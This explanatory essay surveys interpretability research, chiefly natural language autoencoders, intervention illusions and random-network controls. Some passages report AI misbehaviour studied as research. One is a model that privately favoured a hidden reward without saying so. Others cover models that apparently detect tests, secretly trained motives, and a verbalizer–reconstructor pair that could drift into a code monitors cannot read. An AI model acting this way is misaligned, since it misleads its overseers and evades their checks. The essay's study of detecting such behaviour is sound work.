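Researchers can publish, criticise and check a probe or a circuit diagram. A conversation with a model is harder to check because it depends on who is asking, what they already know and how they phrase things, and the model may answer differently the next time. If one researcher comes away understanding a model and another does not, it is hard to say whether the method, the model or the researcher was responsible. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that this makes controlled comparisons exceptionally difficult. Being able to check explanations also matters outside research. Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) warn in *Interpreting Agentic Systems* that when nobody can trace how an AI system reached a decision, it is hard to audit the system or hold anyone accountable, particularly in regulated fields.

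Kim and colleagues reply that the model can write a report at the end of a conversation, like the minutes of a meeting, which others can read and dispute. They also suggest that language models could stand in for people in early tests, to make those tests cheaper to repeat. The report would give researchers something in common to argue about, but it would not be independent evidence, because the same model would have written both the explanation and the report. Using models as stand-ins has a similar weakness. "Lack" worked on both Gemma and Gemini, so an explanation could succeed with a simulated student and mean nothing to a human one.

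A better reply is that researchers do not need to reproduce the conversation if they can reproduce what people learned from it. Two researchers could question a model in different ways and then predict its behaviour on the same unseen cases, just as students with different tutorials can sit the same exam. Their conversations might need to differ because they came with different questions. *Explanation for Whom?* points out that the usual measures of an explanation, such as its faithfulness and stability, give little indication of whether it answers what someone asked.

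## Models that describe their own activations in words

People who question a chatbot about itself have to judge its answers by what it does later. In May 2026, Anthropic released natural language autoencoders, a method that scores a model's descriptions automatically. One language model describes an activation in ordinary English, and another tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains that researchers can't check a description against the right answer because nobody knows what an activation encodes. They can instead compare the rebuilt activation with the original.

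Both models learned English from human writing, but during this training no person tells them whether they are using it correctly. The method therefore tests whether the usage they learned from human writing is enough to determine what a description means.

### The round trip

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) begin with two copies of the model they want to study. They ask the first copy, the verbalizer, to describe an activation, which they insert into the request in place of one word's embedding. The verbalizer writes a few short paragraphs, and the second copy, the reconstructor, reads them without seeing the activation. The reconstructor has only the layers up to the one the activation came from, and a simple learned formula converts its activation at the end of the text into an estimate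 of the original.

If h is the original activation and ĥ the rebuilt one, training tries to minimise the average of

‖h − ĥ‖²

which is the squared distance between them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance of the activations from their mean)

A perfect reconstructor scores 1, and one that always guesses the mean activation scores 0.

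Suppose a natural language autoencoder for the ferry network has only two possible descriptions, and the reconstructor maps each one to the average of the activations that description represents.

| Message | Activation | Description | Rebuilt activation | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The 9:15 is running late" | (3, 4, 1) | "A late boat" | (2.7, 3.6, 1.5) | 0.5 |
| "We docked an hour behind schedule" | (2.4, 3.2, 2) | "A late boat" | (2.7, 3.6, 1.5) | 0.5 |
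| "Where do I buy a ticket?" | (1, 0, 2) | "A question" | (0.5, 0, 2.5) | 0.5 |
| "Can I bring my dog?" | (0, 0, 3) | "A question" | (0.5, 0, 2.5) | 0.5 |

Always guessing the mean, (1.6, 1.8, 2), would give an average squared error of 5.2. The FVE is therefore 1 − 0.5/5.2, or about 0.90. (In the real method, researchers first scale every activation to length 1.)

### Why the descriptions are readable

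Two plain copies of the model did not train well, because the verbalizer had never been given an activation in place of a word and wrote nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 read pieces of text and summarise what a language model must be "thinking about" at the end of each one. They trained the verbalizer to write these summaries from the activation at that point, and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the summary. This usually gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4.

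Reinforcement learning then raised the FVE to between 0.6 and 0.8. The verbalizer generates descriptions, and training makes it more likely to write the kind that lead to a small error. Meanwhile, the reconstructor learns to make better use of the descriptions. For Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, this training took a day and a half on 16 specialised chips and raised the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71.

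Fraser-Taliente and colleagues stress that this objective does not require a description to be readable, or even related in meaning to the activation. Gibberish would work just as well if the reconstructor could decode it. In some early runs without Claude's summaries, the text became garbled while the FVE kept rising. Copying the input would also help the reconstructor, and descriptions sometimes quote it, but they are too short to copy all of it.

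The verbalizer learns to write in English from the summaries, and a penalty keeps it writing in English as training continues. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the verbalizer's probabilities for each next word have moved from those it had after learning the summaries. The writing still gets worse with more training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think that enough training would probably turn it into a code, though they have not seen this happen.

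### Looking for a private code

A code could also look like ordinary English. In the ferry example, the verbalizer might write "A question" for messages about late boats and "A late boat" for questions. If the reconstructor learned the same swap, it would rebuild the same activations as before, and the FVE would still be 0.90.

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders through the Lens of Emergent Communication*, proves this in general. Let V be the verbalizer, R the reconstructor, and σ any rule that replaces every text with a different one without merging any two. If the verbalizer applies σ to everything it writes and the reconstructor undoes it, then

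R(σ⁻¹(σ(V(h)))) = R(V(h)),

so every rebuilt activation stays the same, and so does any score calculated from it. The proof doesn't show that trained pairs swap words like this. They start out with English and have no particular reason to. But no score of this kind, however high, could reveal that they had.

Researchers could decipher such a code by seeing what the reconstructor does with each phrase, so it would not be a private language in Wittgenstein's sense. It is closer to what David Lewis called a signalling game, in which one player sees something and sends a signal, and another acts on that signal. As Denamganaï presents Lewis's view, the signals mean whatever the two players have settled on.

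Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for a code by changing the descriptions before the reconstructor read them. Paraphrasing them, reordering their points or translating them into French lowered the FVE only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training. Shortening them to two or three sentences, or removing contradictions, lowered it much more, but these changes also remove information. The results are evidence against a code that depends on particular words or their order, but weaker evidence against one that depends on topics. If a pair had swapped late boats and questions, a French description of a late boat might still lead the reconstructor to the activation for a question.

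A more direct test is to give the descriptions to a reconstructor that never trained with the verbalizer. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, did this with small models and stories generated from templates, so the true content of every activation was known. In all five ordinary training runs, the verbalizer and its reconstructor developed a code in which the reconstruction depended on false claims. With a separately trained reconstructor, the share of these false claims that affected the reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23%. True claims still affected it, so the new reconstructor wasn't simply worse at using the descriptions.

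Results for larger models are more mixed. Denamganaï had reconstructors turn a description and several possible accounts of a conversation into activations, then choose the account closest to the description. For Qwen2.5-7B, a reconstructor made for Gemma did about as well as the verbalizer's own reconstructor. For Gemma-3-12B, the verbalizer's own reconstructor did better by about 12 percentage points on Denamganaï's scale, but it did worse once the true account had been reworded. In *Natural Language Autoencoders*, Lin and Chanin (2026) gave a Gemma reconstructor labels that another model had written for sparse autoencoder features. The rebuilt directions were almost always far from the real ones, but Lin and Chanin suspect that their method was at fault, since a feature's direction is not a complete activation.

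### Invented details

The descriptions contain many false claims. For example, when the model was reading the first line of a rhyme about a carrot, the description included the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that such invented details were about as common at the end of training as at the beginning.

The descriptions are more reliable about broad themes than about details. For Claude Opus 4.6, the text supported 64% of claims about its theme, 28% of claims about a person or thing in it, and 24% of claims about other details. When the text was about Korean history, for instance, a description might name a historical record that the text never mentioned. Claims that recurred in the descriptions for neighbouring words were also more likely to be true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore read the descriptions for recurring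 themes and check what they find with other methods.

Zhang and Turner (2026), in *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, tested how much the reconstructor depends on descriptions being true. They trained two pairs on Qwen2.5-7B, one starting from ordinary summaries and the other from summaries in which they had asked Claude to make every statement false. Another Claude model then compared the claims with the text.

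| Starting summaries | FVE at the start | FVE at the end | Plausible claims at the start | Plausible claims at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| False | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The second pair rebuilt activations almost as well as the first but made less than a tenth as many plausible claims. Reinforcement learning also made the first pair's claims less plausible. These were small autoencoders for an older model, and their descriptions were much worse than those for Opus 4.6, so the percentages may not apply to Opus 4.6. But its autoencoder had an FVE of only 0.61, which is another sign that the score does not always track whether the claims are true.

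A few true words may explain this. The false summaries usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, and a pair that Zhang and Turner trained only on the final paragraph, which is about that word, reached an FVE of 0.67. Alternatively, the false claims may act as a code, varying with the text in a regular way that the reconstructor can learn.

Training removes words that carry no information. Zhang and Turner added the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every starting summary. The verbalizer learned to repeat it, but stopped within 100 rounds of reinforcement learning. The sentence was the same for every activation, so it used up space without helping the reconstructor.

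Individual details often make no difference to the reconstruction, whether they are true or false. When Dingeto replaced specific claims in another Qwen autoencoder's descriptions with false alternatives, only about 2% of the replacements noticeably affected the reconstruction. This is probably an underestimate, because the reconstructor responds only weakly to such changes. Still, the reconstruction score collapsed when Dingeto hid the content words but not when the descriptions were paraphrased, so it seems to depend on the gist.

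Denamganaï tested how useful the descriptions are to someone who has to rely on them. A language model read a description and tried to pick the true account of a conversation from a set in which every other account had one or two claims changed. The baseline was the model's score when it read a description of a different conversation. The correct description closed only 12% of the gap between that baseline and a perfect score for Qwen, and about 25% for Gemma. Reading the conversation itself closed 92% to 100%. The descriptions were much more useful for identifying which of several conversations they came from.

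### Changing a rhyme

Opus 4.6 followed the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with a line ending in "rabbit", and descriptions of its activation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited one description, replacing "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese". They ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two results to the model's activation at the line break.

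When the change was large enough, "rabbit" disappeared, and about half the time the line ended in "mouse" or "house". Other attempts failed oddly, as in "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". The model may store part of its plan for the rhyme in other layers or at other words.

Unlike the FVE, this experiment would reveal whether the pair had swapped the meanings of two words. If the pair used "mouse" for rabbits and "rabbit" for mice, the researchers would have read "mouse" and changed it to "rabbit", and the model would then have written about a mouse. The result is evidence that the pair used these words as English speakers do, and as Opus 4.6 did when it wrote the poem.

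Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran a similar experiment on a claim about the model's reasoning. A user asked for an odd number, but the model's instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and Opus 4.6 usually gave an even number without mentioning the reward. This behaviour was fragile and did not seem to recur in the public version of the model. Changing "rewarded" to "penalized" in the descriptions made odd answers more common than adding a random direction did. They conclude that the description had captured the model's belief about the reward.

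Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, think this shows less. Adding the difference may work like telling the model that even numbers are penalized. That would show that the activation affects the choice of number, but not whether it is a belief, a record of the instructions or a tendency to give a certain answer. This objection mostly doesn't apply to the rhyme experiment, because there the description only had to be right about which word was coming.

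### Questions, secrets and injected concepts

An activation oracle is a model that answers a researcher's questions about an activation, such as what language the text being processed is in. Researchers train it on questions whose answers they already know, often because the answer was in the instructions given to the model they are studying. So people directly determine what counts as a correct answer, but only for the kinds of question they can answer themselves.

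Oracles also have problems outside those questions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording a question could shift their oracles' scores by 10%. One oracle, asked about a request to get past electronic locks, made up an explanation about memorable brand names. A question can also suggest its own answer. An oracle asked "Does the model think the user is Russian?" can guess yes, while a verbalizer always gets the same general request. Denamganaï gave an oracle a general request too, although it wasn't meant to work that way, and its answers closed 19% of the gap for Gemma, slightly less than the autoencoder's.

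Researchers can test either method on a secret they have trained into a model. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) subtracted the original model's activations from those of models trained to conceal a secret word. Descriptions of the difference revealed the word for most of the models. In a harder test, Anthropic had an AI auditor look for the hidden motive behind dozens of odd habits in a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. Without access to the training data, the auditor found the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts with a natural language autoencoder, and in less than 3% with other tools.

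Descriptions of activations can be more useful to a model than the text itself. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, asked Qwen3-8B to identify the native language of people who had written English essays, the period of old books and the age of bloggers. With almost every wording of the questions, it did better when it read descriptions of a few of its activations than when it read the documents. A more capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, did much better from the documents alone. The writers' languages and ages were facts about the world, so the standard for judging the descriptions did not come from the verbalizer or the reconstructor.

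In both methods, a separate copy of the model describes the activations. In 2025, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic instead added a direction for a concept to a model's activations and tested whether that same model could report the concept. Models sometimes could. Researchers know which concept they added, so they can tell when a report is wrong. A correct report is harder to interpret, because the added direction may make the model more likely to mention the concept, as the edited description made Opus 4.6 write "mouse".

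Bazzani and Mossing ran a similar test on natural language autoencoders, injecting 58 concepts into an early layer of Qwen3-8B. A verbalizer that received activations from 28 layers mentioned the concepts more often than one that received a single later layer. They also tried to reduce invented details by having a language model reward claims that the text supported and penalise claims that the text contradicted. This made the descriptions substantially more accurate, but also less likely to mention an injected concept. The reward may have discouraged the verbalizer from reporting anything that wasn't in the text, including injected concepts. When they used this reward throughout training instead of briefly at the end, the descriptions became vague.

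### Whether the two copies only agree with each other

A natural language autoencoder can be wrong in a way that Wittgenstein's diarist cannot. The activation comes from a third copy of the model that training does not change, and a description fails if the rebuilt numbers are far from that activation, even if the verbalizer and the reconstructor agree. The loss of the sentence about Carthage illustrates this standard, as does the finding that removing true claims from a description usually increases the error more than removing false ones. Both models also start with human usage, and some of their words pass a test like the one with the rhyme. A defender can therefore say that the round trip corrects descriptions much as a listener corrects a speaker.

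Šekrst and Geld reply that the round trip checks only whether a description identifies an activation. In their example, a description contains two claims: that the activation occurs with apologetic words such as "sorry", and that it represents the model's decision to break bad news gently. The first claim may be enough for the reconstructor to recover the activation, in which case the second could be false or missing without affecting the score. They compare this to a witness whose description lets the police pick a suspect out of a lineup but doesn't establish what the suspect did.

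I think Šekrst and Geld are right about what the score measures, but their argument doesn't show that the descriptions have no settled meaning. "Wearing my white jacket" is an invention only if the words have their ordinary meaning. If the phrase were a signal in the pair's code, it might be correct. Davidson's interpreter faces the same choice with a speaker who calls emeralds "blue", but researchers have more evidence here. If an outside reconstructor gets as much from the phrase as the pair's own does, or if editing it changes the model's output as English would suggest, they have good reason to read it as English. Inherited usage can then settle what a description means, and the text can show that it is false, even though rebuilding the activation does neither.

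The verbalizer's descriptions cannot settle what the model is thinking. Anthropic reports that they suggested Claude suspected a test on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a common programming test, but in less than 1% of ordinary conversations. Making test questions more realistic tended to lower the rate, and adding a direction for being tested raised it, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had predicted. Šekrst and Geld point out that an activation for artificial-sounding prompts would behave the same way. "Suspects a test" and "artificial prompt" are therefore rival labels, like "delay" and "refund due" in the ferry network. Claude's starting summaries may have influenced which label the verbalizer produced, because it learned from them to describe activations as thoughts.

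Denamganaï tested one claim of this kind for which the answer was known. The models answered multiple-choice questions with a hint in the prompt, and a second run without the hint showed whether it had changed the answer. On one set of questions, when a probe compared an answer that the hint had caused with one that it hadn't, it correctly identified the first 73% of the time for Qwen and 87% for Gemma. The activations therefore contained this information, but none of the more than 1,000 descriptions mentioned a hint, so someone who read only the descriptions would have had no reason to suspect that it had affected anything. Denamganaï looked at only one point in each prompt, and descriptions of other activations might have mentioned the hint.

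## Prediction and intervention as tests of understanding

Someone who understands a network should be able to predict what it will do with inputs nobody has tried, and say how to change its behavior. Testing these abilities is the most popular alternative to requiring a shared practice, because the network does not have to take part. A researcher makes a prediction, runs the network and checks whether the prediction was right.

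Méloux and colleagues, who criticised explanations that also fit random networks, defend a version of this view. They treat an explanation as a simpler model that people can use in place of the network to answer questions about it. Researchers have to choose which questions the explanation must answer, what form it may take and how to measure its errors. For the ferry network, the questions might include "What will the score be for this new message?" and "What will it be if we switch off the third neuron?" An explanation can answer the first kind of question well and still do badly on the second.

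### Matching the output and matching the steps

Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network. They call it explanatorily faithful to the extent that each of its steps also matches the activations at the corresponding layer for a chosen range of inputs.

The network that does addition modulo 113 illustrates the difference. The rule "add the two numbers, and subtract 113 if the total is 113 or more" predicts nearly all of its answers, so it is a behaviourally faithful explanation. It fails the stricter test because the network rotates points around circles and never subtracts 113. Someone who knew only this rule could predict the network's answer to 55 + 71, but not which changes to its activations would make that answer wrong.

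Researchers need a way to translate between a network's activations and the steps of an explanation to compare them, but a translation that is too flexible makes the test too easy to pass. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) cites a result by Sutter and colleagues that powerful enough translations can match any network to any algorithm. In an extreme case, the translation could look up each activation in a table and return the value the explanation predicts. The table would then perform the computation that the researcher attributes to the network. Researchers therefore usually allow only simple translations, such as measuring how far an activation extends along a direction.

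### One neuron, three patterns

A correct prediction may hold only for the kind of text a researcher used. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked at the sentences that most strongly activated neurons in BERT's last layer. Among Quora questions, neuron 221 responded most to those about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia, its top sentences described historical events and began with a date. In novels, they were about people taking things such as a business card or a walkie-talkie out of a pocket or briefcase.

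Two people then looked for patterns in groups of ten sentences, without knowing which groups were random. Both found a pattern in 20 of the 25 groups that most activated a neuron and in 27 of the 33 groups that lay furthest along a random direction, but in only 4 of the 29 groups of randomly chosen sentences. Since random directions produced patterns about as often as neurons did, the patterns seem to be only weak evidence for the neurons' labels. Each neuron also had an average of 2.5 different patterns across four collections of text.

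Bolukbasi and colleagues think this happens mainly because BERT gives similar sentences similar activations, so the sentences furthest along any direction are likely to be about similar things. Each collection of sentences also has its own range of activations, so the furthest sentences differ from one collection to the next.

Another test was whether particular words became steadily more or less common as a neuron's activation rose. This was true of 27% of word-neuron pairs in the novels and 22.7% in the Wikipedia passages, but only 7.4% in both. If the two sets of results were unrelated, about 6% of pairs would appear in both by chance.

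Some labels may be less vulnerable to this problem. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that a neuron which makes a particular next word more likely should favour that word in any context. Its examples for each neuron also came from at least two parts of a varied collection of text. The paper accepts that the problem could still arise if a neuron were strongly active in only one kind of text.

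A label that works for only one collection can still be useful. If the ferry company receives only passenger messages, it may not care what its network would do with a novel.

### Interventions that take another route

Interventions seem to give stronger evidence, but they can produce the expected result through a route that the network does not normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, give a very small example. A network takes a number x and computes three hidden numbers, (x, 0, x). Its output is twice the second plus the third, which equals x. The first hidden number has no effect on the output, and the second would have one if it were not always zero.

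To find out where the network stores its input, a researcher runs it on 5 and then on 1. During the second run, they set the hidden numbers' component along some direction to its value from the first run. If the output changes from 1 to 5, the direction seems to hold the input. The third hidden number passes this test, as it should. But the direction halfway between the first two, (0.71, 0.71, 0), also passes. The change turns (1, 0, 1) into (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The researcher predicted the output correctly, but the network never uses its second hidden number without this intervention.

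Makelov and colleagues found what they believe is the same effect in GPT-2 Small, an early language model from OpenAI. Given a sentence about Mary and John going shopping that breaks off after "John gave a bottle of milk to", the model predicts "Mary". To do this, it seems to compute whether the repeated name came first or second. They used distributed alignment search, which trains a direction so that copying the amount along it from one run to another has the desired effect. They copied from a run on a sentence with the names in the opposite order.

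| What they copied | Fall in the model's preference for the right name | How often the model chose the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| All the neurons in layer 8 | −8% | 0% |
| The best direction among those neurons | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction, without the part that cannot affect later layers | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The best direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

A fall of more than 100% means that the model preferred the wrong name on average. The first two rows together are suspicious because copying one direction had a large effect, while copying all the neurons slightly strengthened the model's preference for the right name. The third row adds to this suspicion because most of the effect depended on a part of the direction that does nothing by itself. Makelov and colleagues accept the direction in the residual stream as genuine, partly because they could trace how later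 parts of the model used it.

Several developers of distributed alignment search disagreed. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) apply the test from the table's third row to the tiny network. If they take the third hidden number and remove the part that cannot affect the output, the output is only 1.8 instead of 5. The test would therefore reject the third hidden number, even though it does carry the input.

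Their calculation shortens the remaining part and does not scale it back to length 1, although the usual formula for copying along a direction requires this. With that scaling, the output would have been 5. The misleading direction would also have given 5, so the test cannot distinguish the two in this network with or without the scaling.

Wu and colleagues also think the evidence from GPT-2 is weak. The model chose the wrong name only 4.2% of the time, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. The other measure, the fall in the model's preference for a name, can overstate the effect. A model whose confidence in a name falls from 50.5% to 50.25% has lost half its preference without changing its answer. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a fall of almost half still matters, since three components with the same effect would change the answer.

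Whether an unusual route is a problem depends on what the researcher claims. A researcher who only wants GPT-2 to output "John" can use any route that works, but one who claims that the model normally stores the order of the names in a certain place needs the normal route. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) make this point in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* and show that three common kinds of intervention push activations outside their usual range. Suppose a network's usual activations fill a disc of radius 1. If a researcher combines the first coordinate of a point at the right-hand edge with the second coordinate of a point at the top, the result is 1.41 from the centre, outside the disc, and the network never produces it without intervention.

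Liu and Chen tried to find out how often such interventions mislead researchers. They gave four language models hidden routes that did nothing on any of the test prompts. They could then switch the routes off to see which of about 1.4 million interventions depended on them.

Checking whether the altered activation looked unusual did not help identify misleading interventions, which succeed through a hidden route. Each measure's score is the chance that it rates a misleading success as more suspicious than a genuine one, so guessing would score 0.5. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", two common measures scored between 0.21 and 0.46, which means the misleading interventions often looked more normal than the genuine ones. Holding later neurons within their usual ranges and checking whether the effect survived worked better. This test scored 0.82 or more when the hidden route pushed single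 neurons outside those ranges, but between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models when only the combination of neuron activations was unusual.

Distributed alignment search used hidden routes when they were available. On the pronoun task, 81% to 100% of its successes depended mostly on routes that pushed neurons out of range. But in unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, Liu and Chen's check flagged at most 0.8% of successful interventions. In Qwen2.5-7B, it flagged about 30% of successes on one task, after Liu and Chen kept the search from using the directions most likely to be genuine. So the problem may be rare in ordinary use, although the check could have missed routes that left every neuron within its usual range.

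### Features in random networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found places in its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because the analysis checked many places without allowing for coincidence. Méloux and colleagues recommend a similar control for AI, in which researchers apply their method to a network that cannot have learned anything.

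In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) compared sparse autoencoders for trained and random versions of Pythia language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights. They made several random versions of each model, including one with all the weights replaced by random numbers of similar size and another that was the model before training. They trained autoencoders on every version, then had a larger language model label 100 features from each autoencoder. They scored each label by testing whether the larger model could use it to recognise passages in which the marked words were the ones that activated the feature.

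For the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. Scores were close to chance only in another version that gave a word new random numbers every time it appeared.

The labels for random networks may have been correct. A random network still turns the word "coffee" into the same numbers each time, so one of its features can respond to "coffee". But a good label doesn't show that training taught the network something. Heap and colleagues also measured how many different words activated each feature. In the random networks, most features responded to one word or a few. In the trained ones, features in later layers responded to a wider variety, as one would expect if they represented something more abstract.

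Heap and colleagues do not conclude that autoencoders find nothing in trained models. The random versions of their smallest models scored noticeably worse than the trained ones. The paper also cites two studies in which trained networks did much better than random ones, one of single-layer language models and one of chess-playing models. Whether a high score means anything therefore seems to depend on the network and the data, and researchers cannot know without running the control.

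Rebuilding activations accurately is not enough to show understanding either. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested four kinds of autoencoder on artificial data made from known features. Three of them accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data but recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features.

Méloux and colleagues also suggest less drastic controls, such as randomising the weights in only one part of the network or using a version from halfway through training. If many explanations fit because the method can fit almost anything, as a powerful probe can, they recommend allowing only simpler explanations. If the network has several routes that could each produce the behaviour, they recommend more precise interventions to find out which one it uses.

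### Practical results or complete understanding

Results like these contributed to a dispute about the goals of interpretability research. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that they had used sparse autoencoders to detect harmful intent in users' requests, including kinds of request not in the training data. Simple linear probes did better and needed little compute, so the team made basic research on autoencoders a lower priority.

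Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, got similar results when they used autoencoders to look for misleading patterns and poor-quality data. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, a post about that research, describes how promising results repeatedly "tricked" the researchers until they found a stronger simple method for comparison.

These comparisons count against autoencoders as detectors. They are weaker evidence about understanding, because a probe can detect harmful requests without explaining how the model handles them. Still, supporters of autoencoders had often cited success on such tasks as evidence that the features were real, and that evidence is weaker if a simpler tool does equally well.

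In its later "pragmatic" programme, the DeepMind team judges research by progress on measurable tasks that stand in for a safety goal. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting or probing, and inventing new ones only when those fail. It allows researchers to follow their curiosity for a limited time, after which they should test their findings on a task. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, describes Anthropic research on whether a Claude model detected that it was being tested, in which adding a direction to the model's activations worked better than more complex methods. Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda in 2025, reports that Nanda considers the most ambitious version of the field "probably dead".

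AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) goes further and argues that complete mechanistic understanding was the wrong goal all along. Meteorologists do not follow every molecule in the air, and nobody should expect to follow every neuron in a model. The essay gives three main reasons:

- **Size:** the weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, while people can keep only about a paragraph in mind.
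- **Exceptions:** a short explanation leaves out unusual cases, which is where many of the dangers are.
- **Track record:** methods have repeatedly caused excitement and then disappointed. For example, researchers spent months finding the parts of one large model that handled a certain task, and those parts did less well when the format of the task changed slightly.

The essay's author prefers to study patterns across many neurons, a method the author has helped to develop.

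People can understand things that they can't keep in mind all at once, which weakens the argument from size. Doctors don't remember everything in a medical library, for example, but they can look up the part they need and connect it to what they know. The argument from exceptions is better, but it also applies to the author's own approach. A direction for honesty that summarizes thousands of neurons is also a short description, and it may leave out the one conversation in which the model lies.

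In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, defended the ambitious aim, which he compared to a highly accurate brain scan that could reveal a tendency to lie or seek power. He expected researchers to have such a scan within five to ten years. Anthropic's nearer goal was to reliably detect most problems with a model by 2027. Amodei argued that watching a model's behaviour is a poor way to find deception, since a deceptive model would try to behave well. He also described an exercise in which one team gave a model a flaw and several others tried to find it. Multiple teams succeeded, some using interpretability tools. This result is encouraging, but it doesn't show that those teams would have failed without the tools.

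A scan of this kind would not require complete understanding. Doctors can recognise a tumour in a brain scan without knowing how the brain forms a thought. Amodei and the pragmatists therefore disagree mainly about whether a detailed account of the model's workings is the best way to detect problems.

Others worry that requiring every project to show results will harm research. One reader of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* replied that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before they had the theories. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a forum post, argues that if researchers must beat simple tools on a task, the work that survives will be whatever did so, even if other work explained more. This risk is real, but the misleading neuron in BERT shows the risk of not testing at all. Its discoverers might still believe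 that it was about songs if they hadn't run a test that their interpretation could fail.

### When an AI assistant does the interpreting

Researchers may be able to hand much of this work to AI. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, a forum post, proposes training AI assistants on tasks that seem to require knowledge of another model's internals, such as predicting the effects of interventions or choosing which neurons to switch off to stop a behaviour. With enough data, an assistant might become better at these tasks than any person.

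The post's main example is the Predictive Concept Decoder. Its encoder turns a model's activations into a short list of concepts, and its decoder uses only that list to predict what the model will do and to answer people's questions. People can therefore inspect the list to see all the information the decoder gets about the activations. The post says this would ensure that "some agent" completely understands the model, even if that agent is the assistant.

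Suppose the ferry company replaces its network with a chatbot and trains an assistant to study the chatbot. The assistant correctly predicts which passengers the chatbot will promise a refund, and identifies which neurons to switch off to prevent a mistake. When the staff ask why, it gives them a list of 4,000 concepts that none of them can follow. The staff can predict and change the chatbot's behaviour in new cases, but it would be strange to say they understand it.

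The main philosophical accounts agree that the staff do not understand the chatbot. Without asking the assistant, the staff cannot foresee even roughly what the chatbot will do, so they lack the skill that de Regt requires. Strevens would say they have not grasped the explanation, because they can't recognise its concepts for themselves. They resemble the scanners who picked out protons for physicists, except that somebody else does even the picking out. On Wilkenfeld's account, they are like people who can only start a program. They do have the practical kind of understanding that de Jong and De Haro describe, because they know how to use the assistant to get what they want. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare a prediction without an explanation to an oracle's prophecy, which people can believe only because the oracle has been right before.

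It is harder to say whether the assistant understands the chatbot. If it secretly ran a copy of the chatbot and reported the result, it would make perfect predictions without understanding anything, at least by Wilkenfeld's standard. It would have a better claim to understanding if it worked from a much shorter description and could also predict the effects of kinds of intervention it had not seen in training. But the staff would not understand the chatbot just because the assistant did, any more than a patient understands a disease because they have a good doctor.

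The prediction test therefore has to be about the person. Researchers could ask staff to predict the chatbot's behaviour before they use the assistant, while they use it, and on new cases once they no longer have it. If staff predict well only with the assistant, they have a useful instrument, but if they still predict better afterwards than they did at first, they have learned something about the chatbot. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* suggests rewarding assistants for how well people do with their answers, using another language model to stand in for the people. That model could not replace staff in the final test, which measures what they themselves have learned.

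The assistant needs the same controls as any other method. Researchers could give it a network with random weights and see whether it describes that network's thoughts as confidently as it describes a trained network's. They could also give it a model with a hidden route and see whether it can tell which interventions depend on the route. Researchers can run these tests without fully understanding the assistant, just as a biologist can use a microscope without being able to build one. But a good record on tests is weaker evidence of how the assistant will perform in situations unlike the tests.

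Staff who question the assistant, dispute its answers and settle disputes with a new intervention would have something like a shared practice with it, but the chatbot under study would have no part in that practice. If the staff and the assistant disagreed about whether to call one of the chatbot's concepts "late boat" or "angry passenger", they could test the concept on a calm message about a late boat without asking the chatbot what it meant.
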